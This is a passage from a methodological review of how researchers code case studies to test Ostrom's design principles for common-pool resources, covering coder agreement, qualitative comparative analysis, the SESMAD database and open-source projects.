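Of the 91 studies, the 60 that discussed the principles openly had an average score of 3.60, and the 31 that never mentioned them averaged 3.97, a difference that could be chance. So authors with Ostrom's list in mind do not seem to have been more favourable to it. But an author who has never heard of the list can still describe the rules more favourably because the outcome was good. The risk would be greater for AI delegation, where the only account of a project may come from the company that sold the system. Coders should take their information on the rules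 and the outcome from different sources wherever they can.

The team later conceded some of these points. After Eduardo Araral criticised the analysis in an article on Ostrom and Hardin, Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and Arnold (2016) replied in *Design principles in commons science* that he had made factual errors. But they agreed that it is hard to untangle how the variables affect one another, and that the analysis had combined different kinds of outcome under one heading. They considered both to be important problems for commons research as a whole.

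The article ends with a revised list of principles in which 4B is about monitoring the resource, as in Ostrom's Nobel lecture. The phi of 0.79 was calculated for a different version of 4B, the one used in the coding, so it isn't evidence for monitoring the condition of a resource.

### The case against fixed boundaries

The first principle drew more criticism than any other. Cleaver (1999), in *Paradoxes of Participation*, describes villages in rural Zimbabwe where different decisions involved different groups of people. Villagers managed household water at each water point and within the village, but decisions about grazing land and water for cattle involved people from three villages. Rain-making ceremonies, which reinforced the rules on using resources, involved a still wider group. The system depended on leaving some rights of access vague, so that people could keep negotiating and avoid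 open conflict. Cleaver suspects that development agencies like clear boundaries because such boundaries make it easier to deliver goods and facilities, and that they may not match anything in village life.

Turner argued that the rules of access in farming and herding communities are often open to political pressure and that boundaries on the ground shift. Niamir-Fuller described herding groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, that manage overlapping zones together and negotiate access to other areas as needed. This makes sense where rain falls in different places from year to year, because a fixed boundary could leave a herd without grass.

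Cox and colleagues reply that several of these critics also reject open access and want boundaries that are more fluid than they take Ostrom's to be. Cox and colleagues also treat the principles as probabilistic rather than as laws, so a commons that does well with vague boundaries does not refute them. They deny that the principles have to be a blueprint for every village, and suggest working out which types of arrangement suit which types of problem.

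The case data support the reply better for user boundaries than for resource boundaries. Only 2 of the 24 cases without clear user boundaries succeeded, compared with 4 of the 11 without clear resource boundaries. The resource-boundary result is the only one that fails the two-sided test. This pattern would fit herders who know which groups have a claim to a pasture but draw no firm line around it.

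But the data are a weak test of the critics' objection. Only 6 of the 91 studies dealt specifically with pastures, and a variable with two values can't record a boundary that people renegotiate every season. One coder might give the Sahel herders a 1 because everyone knows whom to ask for access, while another might give them a 0 because there is no fixed boundary. If coders tended to choose 1, the critics' own success stories would count as evidence for clear boundaries. A codebook could avoid this by giving negotiated access its own value.

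Critics raised similar doubts about other principles. In *Moral Ecological Rationality, Institutions and the Management of Common Property Resources* (2000), Cleaver described people in Nkayi District, Zimbabwe, who would rather spend time reaching agreement than impose penalties. Coders looking for graduated sanctions could easily miss what kept people cooperating there. Coders could also misjudge participation. Cleaver and Kaare found that fewer women than men spoke at village meetings in Tanzania. The men spoke for themselves, but each woman spoke for other women, who had chosen her for that meeting and told her what to say. A coder who counted speakers would conclude that most women had no part in the decision.

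## The Arizona recoding: coder agreement and combinations of principles

Cox and colleagues tested one principle at a time and did not report how often their coders agreed. A team at Arizona State University later recoded most of the same cases. *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons* describes the coding and how far the coders agreed, and Baggio and colleagues used the data to look for combinations of principles associated with success.

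### Coding 69 cases again

The team took 69 of the 77 cases: 25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries. It left out other kinds of resource so that it could combine its data with the Indiana database. It used 57 variables, 21 for outcomes and 36 for the principles, and took 45 of the 57 from the Indiana manual. For most principles, coders answered narrower questions before they decided whether the principle was present. For principle 4B, they recorded whether users watched one another, whether there was an official guard and who chose the guard.

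Usually three people coded each case separately, noted the passages that supported their answers, and then met to agree on a group code. For one case, a fishing village south of Mombasa, they had to rate the quality of the catch at the end of the period on a five-point scale. One coder gave it a 4, citing a passage about declining fish stocks, and another gave it a 3. The third entered "missing", pointing out that the study reported fewer fish but did not mention their quality. The group settled on "missing", which seems right.

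The team also changed the definition of success. The older definition required long-term success, but most cases covered only a short period, partly because Cox and colleagues had split some histories into separate cases. The Arizona team therefore dropped the long-term requirement and counted a case as a success if people used the resource sustainably and without conflict among themselves. A village with a healthy forest and a bitter feud over it could be a success under the older definition and a failure under the new one. (Absence of conflict is also close to what principle 6 is meant to bring about, so cause and outcome overlap.)

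Because the team wanted to replicate the earlier study, it did not screen out cases with too little information. Some cases were described in only a paragraph of a longer document. Others covered the state of the resource but not relations among the users, or the reverse.

Even so, the Arizona team filled in 85 per cent of the fields for the eleven principles. In Cox and colleagues' data, only 57 per cent of the pairs of values, one for a principle and one for success, were usable. One likely reason is that the Arizona coders could mark a principle as present if they inferred it from the author's description. This gave them more data but also more room to disagree.

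### How far the coders agreed

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. It can be low even when coders mostly agree, as happened when one team judged overall success. The team's published scores are consistent with three coders judging three cases and giving the same code in eight of the nine judgments.

Each case has three pairs of coders. All six pairs agreed on the two unanimous cases and one pair agreed on the third, so 7 of 9 pairs agreed, or 78 per cent. But if two codes were drawn at random from a pool this lopsided, they would match (8/9)² + (1/9)² = 80 per cent of the time. The team did slightly worse than chance:

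(0.778 − 0.802) / (1 − 0.802) = −0.125

This is Fleiss' kappa, which is closely related to alpha. The published alpha for the same codes is −0.06. It differs because alpha includes a correction for small samples. With three cases and almost no variation among them, a single disagreement is enough to bring the score down to about zero, so the low score is not a sign that the coders were especially careless.

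The team calculated these scores only after it had finished coding. It left out five Spanish-language cases with only two coders and four cases whose trio had coded nothing else together, which left 60 cases and 13 trios. It then grouped the 57 variables under eleven headings and calculated an alpha for each trio under each heading. Ratajczyk and colleagues published the sums of these alphas over the 13 trios, and dividing by 13 gives the means.

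| What the coders judged | Sum of 13 alphas | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries (1A, 1B) | 8.46 | 0.65 |
| Collective choice (3) | 8.04 | 0.62 |
| Monitoring (4A, 4B) | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| Right to organise (7) | 7.54 | 0.58 |
| Overall success | 7.37 | 0.57 |
| Graduated sanctions (5) | 7.14 | 0.55 |
| Environmental outcomes | 6.81 | 0.52 |
| Social outcomes | 6.66 | 0.51 |
| Local fit and proportionality (2A, 2B) | 6.43 | 0.49 |
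| Conflict resolution (6) | 6.42 | 0.49 |
| Nested enterprises (8) | 5.63 | 0.43 |

The mean of all 143 scores is 0.55, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. Krippendorff recommends 0.80 for firm conclusions and allows tentative ones from 0.667. None of the eleven heading means reaches 0.667. Averaged over the headings, the best trio scored 0.73 and the worst 0.33.

Ratajczyk and colleagues call the scores defensible because many were above 0.65, some variables were subjective, many values were missing and the team was still refining its questions as it worked. This defence is fair for the boundary codes but weak for nested enterprises. The team deserves credit for publishing the scores. It lists eleven earlier works on the commons, including *Governing the Commons*, that leave out this kind of test.

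The scores are also hard to interpret. The team treated "missing" as a value like any other, so coders counted as agreeing when they all found no information in a text. One trio got a perfect 1 on nested enterprises because all three coders had entered "missing" for every question in both of their cases. Without that trio, the mean for nested enterprises falls to 0.39. The team also treated the five-point scales as unordered labels, so a 4 and a 5 counted as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5. This probably made agreement on environmental outcomes look worse than it was.

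The later analysis used the group codes, while alpha measures agreement among individuals before they met. Three people comparing notes should catch some mistakes, so the group codes may be more reliable than the individual codes behind the alpha values in the table. To find out, the team would have needed a second trio to code some of the same cases.

### Drift and persuasive coders

Coders' standards can change during a long project, which methodologists call coder drift. Someone who has read thirty ethnographies may apply a rule more loosely than she did at the start, or add considerations of her own. The Arizona coders realised after finishing that their coding of overall success might have drifted. When they rechecked some of the cases, they found signs in their notes that several of them had considered more than the outcome variables. Ratajczyk and colleagues report that the coders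 had nevertheless agreed on success in all but two cases. This must refer only to the rechecked cases, because one trio had failed to agree unanimously on any of its three cases.

Group discussion has a different weakness, which is that a coder who argues forcefully can win even when the text doesn't support her. The team found that each person's original codes matched the group's final ones between 81 and 97 per cent of the time. One coder swayed each of the other six more often than they swayed that coder.

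The most influential coder may have swayed the group by being confident or by having read more carefully. The team noticed that coders who had recorded more supporting passages also had an advantage. The agreed code alone doesn't show whether evidence or confidence settled a dispute, so researchers should keep every coder's original answers, as this team did. They could also ask someone outside the group to decide a sample of the disputes from the written evidence.

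Some disagreement probably came from unsettled definitions. Two members of the team wrote a fuller manual in 2015, after the coding. In its entry on conflict resolution, they suggest that a place where users exchange information might be enough for principle 6, and add that "this needs to be further discussed". A village where farmers chat about water levels every week but have nowhere to take a dispute could then be coded as either meeting principle 6 or not.

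The entry on graduated sanctions has a similar problem. It defines the principle as present when rule-breakers are likely to face graduated penalties, but coders must ignore whether anybody imposes them. That instruction would hide the difference in enforcement among the three forest communities in Maharashtra.

### The protocol the team recommends

With hindsight, Ratajczyk and colleagues set out how they would run the project again:

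1. **Select the cases.** Start from a research question, exclude cases that lack the information to answer it, and write down how to divide long texts into cases.
2. **Choose the tools.** Consider software that attaches each code to its passage in the text, because coders with spreadsheets lose track of their evidence.
3. **Form the team.** Use at least two coders for each text, and three where they have to infer a lot.
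4. **Define the variables.** Give each variable about a page, with its permitted values, when to use it and when not to, a typical example, an unusual example and a near miss that doesn't count.
5. **Code a sample.** Everyone on the team, including the lead researcher, separately codes a random set of cases from the actual data.
6. **Test and revise.** Calculate the percentage of agreement and a score that allows for chance, rewrite the unclear variables, and repeat until agreement is acceptable.
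7. **Code everything.** Check agreement at least once along the way to catch drift.
8. **Test again and publish.** Report the final agreement scores, the codebook and the assumptions along with the results.

The team itself had skipped or shortened several of these steps. Its trial used three cases from the Indiana database and none from the team's own data. Coders could compare their answers with the original Indiana codes on only 45 variables. They could not do so for the other twelve, overall success and the presence of each of the eleven principles, which the main analysis would use.

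The manual's one-page descriptions are also unfinished, and many of the spaces for examples contain only "NEED EXAMPLE". Near misses are especially useful to coders and would be worth collecting from the disputes in the trial round. For example, if two coders disagree over whether an editor who skims an AI-written article has checked it, the codebook should include that article.

Three coders answering 57 questions on each of 69 cases produce more than 11,000 codes before they meet to compare answers. A small-budget project on AI delegation would do better to cut variables than to rely on one coder, because it needs a second coder to find out which variables can be coded consistently.

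### More principles, more success

By the new definition, 39 of the 69 cases were successes and 30 were failures. Baggio and colleagues found an average of 8.7 principles in the successes and 4.3 in the failures.

They also report that every case with ten or eleven principles succeeded. But in their breakdown by resource, the success rate for cases with "more than 9" principles is 86 per cent for irrigation systems and 83 per cent for forests. These statements can't both be true, unless they meant the breakdown to include cases with exactly nine.

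The averages may also exaggerate the difference or hide part of it, because a principle could count only if the author of the case mentioned it. Information was missing for 32 per cent of the principle fields in fisheries, compared with 12 per cent in forests and 6 per cent in irrigation systems. A successful fishery that was described only briefly would therefore appear to have few principles.

The team also found that rules that fit local conditions (2A) and benefits in proportion to contributions (2B) often appeared together in successes and rarely in failures. Baggio and colleagues consider these two central to success in all three kinds of resource. However, coder agreement on principle 2 was among the lowest, with a mean alpha of 0.49. Random coding errors would normally weaken a pattern like this, so finding it despite the low agreement is some evidence that it is real. But the errors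 may not have been random, because the same people coded the rules and the outcome from the same text.

### How qualitative comparative analysis works

Counting principles can't show whether monitoring helps only where there are also penalties, or whether one principle can stand in for another. The team used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which Charles Ragin introduced in 1987, to look for such combinations. Researchers list every possible combination of conditions in a truth table and enter how the cases with each combination turned out. This invented table covers 30 village canals and three principles:

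| Rules fit the place | Monitors | Graduated sanctions | Canals | Successes | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| No | Yes | No | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| No | No | No | 6 | 0 | 0.00 |
| No | No | Yes | 0 | – | – |

A combination's consistency is the share of its cases that succeeded. If the researchers set the cut-off at 0.80, the top three rows pass. The first two rows differ only in sanctions, so sanctions make no difference there, and the rows reduce to one route to success, "rules fit the place and there are monitors". The first and third rows differ only in whether the rules fit, so they reduce to a second route, "there are monitors and graduated sanctions".

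Coverage is the share of all successes that a route accounts for. Eleven canals have fitting rules and monitors, and ten of them succeeded, so the consistency of that route is 10/11, or 0.91. There were 16 successes in all, so the route's coverage is 10/16, or 0.63. The two routes together cover 14 of the 16 successes.

A condition is sufficient if success follows whenever it is present, and necessary if success never happens without it. Monitors are part of both routes, but they are not necessary, because one canal in the fourth row succeeded without them. Neither route covers that canal, and a condition that appears in every route is necessary only for the successes those routes cover.

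No canal in the table has graduated sanctions alone, so that row is empty. Researchers can leave out an empty row or assume an outcome for it, which may give them a simpler answer that depends partly on the assumption. Three conditions produce only eight rows, but eleven produce 2¹¹, or 2,048.

### Four combinations from 27 cases

QCA requires a value for every condition, so a single blank excludes a case. Only 15 per cent of the values were missing, but just 27 of the 69 cases had all eleven, and the other 61 per cent were excluded. If the blanks had been scattered at random, only about eleven cases would have been complete. There were more because the blanks were concentrated in the less detailed studies.

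Baggio and colleagues found four combinations that led to success. Most of them included clear resource boundaries (1B), benefits in proportion to contributions (2B), accountable monitors (4B) and conflict resolution (6). Each combination also had five or six of the other seven principles:

| Combination | 1A | 2A | 3 | 4A | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
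| Second | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Fourth | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A dash means the combination does not include the principle. The fourth combination contains everything in the second, plus graduated sanctions. It would be redundant unless the two differed in which of the shared core principles they included. They probably did, since the core principles were in "most" combinations rather than all.

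Clear user boundaries (1A) are in all four, but rules that fit local conditions (2A) are in only two. So the claim that such rules are central to success depends more on which principles occurred together than on the QCA.

The 27 complete cases could fill at most 27 of the 2,048 rows, or 1.3 per cent. When most rows that have any cases have only one, consistency is not very informative, because a row scores 1 if its single case succeeded and 0 if it failed. The combinations describe these cases well but are a poor guide to new ones. It is also hard to separate the effect of a particular combination from that of the number of principles, because a village with nine or ten of the eleven principles also has many of the possible combinations.

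The results for fisheries are the least secure. QCA on the fisheries with complete data found only one route to success, which required all eleven principles. But coders could judge whether monitors were accountable in only 7 of the 20 fisheries, so this result rests on at most seven cases. The team's analysis of which principles occurred together had suggested the opposite, that fisheries could succeed with fewer principles than canals or forests. The missing data could explain both results, because fisheries with blanks seem to have fewer principles and the QCA leaves them out.

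A database of AI delegation could avoid much of this by testing fewer conditions at once. Four conditions make 16 rows, so 60 cases would average nearly four per row. Researchers would have to choose the four before seeing the results, because eleven principles allow 330 sets of four, and some would fit the results by chance.

### Filling the gaps with 0 and then 1

To include the 42 incomplete cases, Baggio and colleagues ran the analysis twice more on all 69 cases, first coding every missing value as if the principle were absent and then as if it were present. If a combination appeared in all three analyses, the missing values probably had little effect on it.

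They measured this with a reliability score, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of the three consistency scores, and calculated a similar score for coverage. They entered 0 for any analysis that did not produce the combination. The reliability score can't fall below 0.42, although they describe it as running from 0 to 1. A combination that has perfect consistency in one analysis and is missing from the other two has scores of 1, 0 and 0. Their standard deviation is 0.58, the largest possible for three scores between 0 and 1. Readers could therefore mistake the worst possible result for a middling one. A combination with equally poor coverage in all three analyses, however, gets a perfect reliability score for coverage.

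Setting all the blanks to 0 or all to 1 also leaves out the mixed cases. The principles left blank could have been mostly absent from the successes and present in the failures, which would be much worse for the theory than either extreme. Researchers could test that case directly. They could also fill the blanks at random in plausible proportions, repeat the analysis a thousand times, and report how often each combination appears.

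Baggio and colleagues took the check as a warning against general recipes. Successes and failures were neatly separated in the 27 complete cases, but much less clearly in the full set. They still concluded that having more than eight principles greatly improves the odds of success, and that failure is more likely without principles 2A, 2B, 4B and 5. This broad pattern is more credible than any of the four combinations.

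Even with complete data, QCA can produce several models that fit equally well. The *RKKRS Reproduction checklist Version 1.0* (2023), from COMPASSS, a network of researchers who use QCA, includes items on whether authors have reported every model their data allow and shared the data in machine-readable form. Reporting every model matters most when there are many conditions and few cases, because a reader who sees only one model cannot know how many others fitted equally well.

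### The cases that did not fit

Nine cases seemed to contradict the expected link between the principles and success. In *An iterative approach to case study analysis*, Barnett, Baggio and colleagues (2016) re-examined these cases qualitatively, looking for influences that the principles leave out. They note that large comparisons are limited because data are often missing and because turning a text into numbers discards important information.

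A case may not fit the theory because the coders misread the study, the study left something out, or an outside influence outweighed good rules. A regression or a truth table treats all of these as noise, but rereading the text can correct a misreading, while an outside influence might require a new variable. Researchers should also reread some of the cases that fit. Otherwise they will correct only the errors that count against the theory, and the theory will appear to fit better whether or not it is right.

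### A test in 50 Indian villages

In *Assessing the institutional foundations of adaptive water governance in South India*, Vallury, Shin and colleagues (2022) applied the Arizona codebook to 50 irrigation villages. They worked with the Foundation for Ecological Security, a non-profit that helps villages write rules for managing water. Reading a village's rules and the minutes of its meetings took three to four hours. The researchers then interviewed the six to eight members of the water committee and held separate discussions with men and women who were not on it. They used these conversations to correct mistakes in the written records and to find out how well villagers knew the rules.

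The foundation's staff still found the codebook confusing after workshops, so the lead author coded seven villages to show them what the questions required. Staff then coded the other 43. The project could afford only one data collector per village, so there are no coder agreement scores.

As in the Arizona data, the more successful villages had more principles, averaging 7.9 where success was high, 6.5 where it was moderate and 5.7 where it was low. But only 3 of the 50 villages had accountable monitors (4B), a principle at the core of most of the Arizona combinations, even though 37 villages were highly successful. Vallury and colleagues speculate that the foundation acted as an outside supervisor. Principles 2A and 2B, which Baggio and colleagues considered central everywhere, occurred together slightly more often in the less successful villages.

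After dropping 4B, the researchers ran a QCA on the other ten principles. It produced one combination, which included every principle except the right to organise, with a consistency of 0.84 and a coverage of 0.39. When they added village size, they found two combinations for small villages, each with nine principles, and one for villages of any size, with all ten. One of the small-village combinations did not require graduated sanctions. Perhaps neighbours or a respected leader in a small village can settle matters without them.

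A consistency of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds, because 74 per cent of the villages were highly successful to begin with and even an irrelevant combination would probably have scored well. The researchers also go too far in concluding that villages will not succeed without the eight principles that appear in every combination. Even the best set of combinations covered only 45 per cent of success, so more than half of it came about in some other way.

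The sample contained few failures because the foundation chose villages that it already worked with and that kept written rules. Researchers studying AI delegation will also be tempted to let a partner choose their cases. A supplier or consultancy could give them access to fifty firms at once, but it would probably choose the firms where it was proudest of its work. Researchers who accept such help should ask for the full list of clients, including former ones, and choose from it themselves.

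## SESMAD: coding large environmental systems

Most of the evidence for the design principles comes from places where the users of a forest or canal can meet. Atlantic bluefin tuna are also a common-pool resource, but the fleets that catch them come from four continents and most of the crews will never meet. In the spring of 2010, a group of young scientists at a conference started the Social-Ecological Systems Meta-Analysis Database (SESMAD) to find out whether the lessons of small commons also held for systems of this size. The project began with fourteen people, all trained to code in the same way. Michael Cox, who led the 2010 review of the principles, also led SESMAD and introduced it in *Understanding Large Social-Ecological Systems* (2014). In its slides for *Cooperation challenges in large, online-based collaborative projects* (2014), the SESMAD team gave a second reason for the project,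 which was that the field had "too many" case studies of doubtful comparability.

### How the tables fit together

The 77 cases in the 2010 review would fit in one table, with a row for each case and a column for each principle. A large system is harder to fit in a row. Bluefin tuna form two stocks, different countries fish each of them, and the eastern fishery changed a good deal in the 1990s. The SESMAD team therefore spread each case over several tables. These are the main ones, with examples from the tuna case (the rule and the theory are invented):

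| Table | What each row holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One social-ecological system | Atlantic bluefin tuna |
| Component | A governance system, actor group or environmental commons | The eastern stock |
| Interaction | How certain components affect one another | Governance of the eastern stock, 1985–1995 |
| Rule | A rule for people who use the commons | No fishing in June |
| Variable | A question and its permitted answers | How clear are the boundaries of the commons? |
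| Theory | A claim that connects variables to an outcome | Clear boundaries prevent overfishing |

In the SESMAD manual, an environmental commons is something that benefits people but whose use or production also does harm, so it can be a fish stock or a pollutant. A governance system is a set of rules, policies and activities for managing the commons. An actor group can be an agency whose staff meet every day, or all the people who fish for Atlantic tuna.

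Linking tables connect these records. In one of them, each row pairs a case with a component, so a case can have many components and a component can belong to many cases. Coders could describe the tuna treaty once and reuse that description in a case about another species.

A governance interaction must have at least one governance system, at least one actor group and exactly one commons, and the software rejects any other combination. The two tuna stocks therefore need separate interactions, although the same treaty covers both. A biophysical interaction consists of exactly two commons, such as a pollutant and the river it enters.

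Each entry in SESMAD's list of variables has a data type (such as an ordered scale or free text), a question for the coder, the permitted answers, a definition and a note on why the variable matters to theory. It specifies which components, roles and sectors the variable applies to, so that someone coding a forest is not asked about marine parks. Coders' answers go into another linking table, where each row holds a component, a variable and a value. Researchers can therefore add a variable by adding a row to the list, without adding a column for every case. This would also suit AI delegation, where coders will keep needing new questions as new kinds of system appear.

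Users can mark a case or study as confirming or contradicting a theory. A reader who doubts a theory about boundaries could then quickly find the cases that contradict it. But deciding that a whole case contradicts a theory takes more judgement than coding one variable, so these marks need at least as much checking as the coded values.

### Atlantic bluefin tuna in the database

In 1966, seventeen countries founded the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), whose members negotiate catch limits that the commission cannot enforce. Epstein, Nenadovic and Boustany applied the SESMAD database to bluefin tuna in *Into the deep blue sea* (2014), and noted that commons researchers had paid little attention to resources spread across an ocean.

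SESMAD's public record has three snapshots, each a governance interaction over a set period. One covers the western tuna stock from 1985 to 2007, and the others cover the eastern stock from 1985 to 1995 and from 2003 to 2007. The coders chose 1985 after consulting experts about the quality of the stock and catch estimates. They stopped at 2007 because scientists keep revising their estimates of young fish for up to five years. The eastern snapshots leave a gap because ranching, which holds live tuna in pens, grew tenfold between 1997 and 2003, and a snapshot that included those years would have mixed two different fisheries.

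Here are some of the coded values, with the coders' reasons in shortened form:

| Component | Variable | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ICCAT members | Costs of exit | Yes | A country that leaves can't trade bluefin with members, notably Japan |
| Eastern members | Differences in interests | High (3) | Countries vary in how much they catch and how far their fishers rely on tuna |
| Eastern members | Trust | Blank | Not applicable |
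| ICCAT governance system | Centralisation | Highly centralised (4) | ICCAT's regulations apply to all members, but they can opt out |
| Eastern stock | Boundaries | Very unclear (1) | Tuna cross the official line between the stocks, and nobody knows how many do |

The reasons are as useful as the values. A 4 for centralisation suggests a powerful authority, and readers learn only from the reason that members can opt out. Readers can also use the reasons to catch mistakes. For example, in the full text for the eastern stock's boundaries, the coders call the official line the "45th parallel", although it is at 45° west and runs north to south.

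The record can show change over time in some variables but not others. Coders attach some variables to an interaction, and these can have a different value in each snapshot. They attach others to a component. Differences in interests belong to the component, so the eastern members have one value for both of their snapshots. If ranching made those countries' interests diverge further, the record would not show it unless coders entered the group a second time.

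The largest gap in the record is that it leaves out fishers. The coders considered including them, but there were a great many and no data at that level, so they coded only countries. All the actor groups are coded as governing organisations and none as commons users, the only role to which coders can attach rules about use. The record therefore covers bargaining between governments, but not whether a Spanish captain can help change the rules he fishes under. The coding is still marked as incomplete.

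The fishery has also changed since 2007. According to ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2026), a page labelled "Generated by ChatGPT", the commission adopted a procedure in 2022 for setting catch limits that allows for mixing between the stocks. A fourth snapshot could show whether the tuna did better after the rules began to account for mixing.

### What five large cases showed

In *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems* (2014), Fleischman, Ban and colleagues compared the tuna case with four others from the database: pollution in the Rhine, the Great Barrier Reef, the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol, and Indonesia's forests. They chose these five because the cases were varied, had a literature to code from and were familiar to the team. Coders checked controversial decisions with outside experts. They also worked together, so there is no measure of how much they would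 have agreed if each had coded alone.

Success was usually partial. In 2004 the Australian government raised the share of the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park closed to fishing from 4 to 34 per cent. Populations of fished species recovered, but coral cover kept falling because of climate change and pollution from the land.

Fleischman and colleagues' findings on each principle, in shortened form, were:

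| Principle | Rhine | Reef | Ozone | Forests | Tuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. User boundaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contested | Yes |
| 1B. Resource boundaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| 2A. Rules fit conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive | No |
| 2B. Benefits match contributions | Yes | Inconclusive | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | No | No | Yes | No, then increasing | No |
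| 4A. Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Weak |
| 4B. Monitors answer to users | Substitute | No | Substitute | No, then increasing | Limited |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Partly | Yes | No | Weak or none | Weak or none |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Substitute | Yes | Substitute | Substitute | No |
| 7. Right to organise | Yes | No | Substitute | Weak | Substitute |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Yes | Minimal | Yes | No, then increasing | Yes |
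| **Outcome** | Partial improvement | Partial improvement | Partial improvement | Continued decline | Continued decline |

"Substitute" means that something else seemed to serve the principle's function. Not every entry matches the article's text, which lists clear user boundaries and nested enterprises among the things the tuna case lacked.

Fleischman and colleagues concluded that both kinds of boundary and both kinds of monitoring were important in all five cases. Monitoring of the resource itself had the clearest link with outcomes. It was strong in the three cases that improved and weaker in the two that declined. Users' participation seemed to matter less than in villages. Australian officials consulted fishers about the reef but made the decisions themselves, and the park still did fairly well.

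None of the five cases clearly supported the principle of accountable monitors (4B), although the 2010 review linked it strongly to success. In large systems, government agencies do most of the monitoring and are only distantly accountable to users. Fleischman and colleagues suggest that other groups can keep the monitors properly motivated. Along the Rhine, environmental groups, waterworks and Dutch farmers' associations played an important part in monitoring.

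The detailed results do not justify the researchers' further claim of strong support for graduated sanctions and conflict resolution in four of the five cases. They found no specific evidence that graduated sanctions clearly influenced the outcome in any case, and they acknowledge that nobody had directly studied conflict resolution in any of them. The best evidence on sanctions comes from the Rhine, where factories faced penalties and cut their pollution, while farmers faced none and pollution from fields was harder to reduce. But the factories also reported their discharges and nobody monitored the farmers, so monitoring could explain the difference just as well.

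The ozone treaty provides for trade sanctions, but members have never used them, so the researchers coded sanctions as absent. Yet compliance is high, and sanctions may have gone unused because the threat of them was enough. A codebook should have a separate value for credible penalties that have not been needed.

Even with perfect coding, five cases are too few for a statistical test. The two cases with weak monitoring are also the two that declined. There are ten ways to choose two cases from five, so a match this good would occur by chance one time in ten. Fleischman and colleagues describe their findings as initial hypotheses for a larger comparison.

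### Do the principles hold at large scale?

That comparison will need many more cases. The 2016 inventory in *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons* listed nine public cases in SESMAD. By June 2026, SESMAD's *ses cases* page listed 21, 14 of them marked as marine protected areas. Some of the other seven are not very large, such as tourism on the Indonesian island of Gili Trawangan. The collection is better suited to comparing marine protected areas than to testing a theory about large systems in general.

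The team has also addressed the inconsistent concepts that Poteete and Ostrom complained about. In *From concepts to comparisons* (2020), Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and colleagues offer the database's variables as a shared set of measures for concepts such as social boundaries, property rights and resource dependence.

Ostrom thought that people with secure rights to a resource may look after it better if they depend on it. Fleischman and colleagues found that heavy dependence encouraged overuse in four of the five large cases. But much of this was the dependence of industries and governments on revenue, which is different from a household's need for firewood, so the two claims may not conflict.

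In *Ostrom, Hardin and the commons* (2014), Eduardo Araral argued that Ostrom's theory fits only small, local commons. Fleischman and colleagues think their results directly contradict this, but that claim is too strong for five cases meant to suggest hypotheses. According to *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons*, Arun Agrawal was more cautious that same year. He thought it fundamentally important to extend Ostrom's arguments to other scales, but said this would take substantial new data, better integration of existing data and more rigorous analysis.

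Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as large. If the users are countries, the group is small. ICCAT started with fewer members than many villages have households, and three countries take most of the western catch. The members' representatives meet every year and can bargain face to face. If the users are fishers, the group is enormous and made up mostly of strangers. Ostrom's theory could hold for the negotiators and fail for the fishers, so both sides would have to agree beforehand on whom to count.

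To support Araral, researchers would need to show that large systems with a given principle do no better than large systems without it, while small systems of the same kind do better with it. A list of large commons that failed would not be enough, because they may have failed for lack of the principles. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of size from the effects of other features that tend to come with it, such as fish that migrate, as tuna do, or sovereign states that find it hard to punish one another, because either could defeat good rules in a small system too.

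Defenders of Ostrom's principles would need more failures to compare with the successes, and stricter definitions. The word "substitute" appears seven times in the table of five cases. If environmental groups can substitute for accountable monitors, and lobbying can substitute for the right to organise, it will be hard to find any large system that lacks the principles. Defenders should therefore list the acceptable substitutes before they look at outcomes. With five successes and five failures, a perfect match between one principle and success would arise by chance 1 time in 252, which is rare enough to be statistically significant even after correcting for eleven tests. Real cases will match less neatly, so defenders would need more than ten cases.

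Snapshots could help both sides establish whether the principle or the recovery came first, but researchers would still have to check what else changed at the time. Deforestation in Indonesia fell after 1998, when democratic reforms gave local people more say, but a severe economic crisis had just brought down the dictatorship and may have slowed logging on its own.

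## Open-source projects and online communities as coded cases

SESMAD's collection is small, but researchers who took commons methods to the internet found records of many thousands of cases, because websites log what their users do and when. In *Internet Success*, Schweik and English (2012) studied SourceForge, a website where programmers work together on open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on. Schweik had been Ostrom's doctoral student, and he and English used the Institutional Analysis and Development framework to choose their questions. The larger of their two datasets covers 174,333 projects as they stood in 2009.

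Copying an open-source program leaves just as much of it for everybody else, so the code is not a common-pool resource. But a project can run out of people willing to work on it, so Schweik and English looked for abandonment where a fisheries researcher would look for overfishing.

### Success and abandonment on SourceForge

Schweik and English first asked eight developers what success and failure meant to them. All eight associated failure with a lack of users. But one objected to calling a project a failure just because it had never released anything, since other projects might use its code. Another pointed out that its programmers might have learned from it. The researchers decided to call projects "abandoned" instead of "failed".

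They divided each project's life at its first public release, because they expected different things to matter before and after it. Schweik and English (2013), in *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action*, give the 2009 totals. These are the classes, with the rules in shortened form:

| Class | Rule | Projects in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned before release | No release at least a year after registering | 67,126 (39%) |
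| Undecided before release | No release yet, but registered less than a year ago | 16,806 (10%) |
| Successful after release | Three or more releases over at least six months, and more than ten downloads | 24,899 (14%) |
| Abandoned after release | Too few releases, or too close together, and none for a year; or hardly any downloads | 53,450 (31%) |
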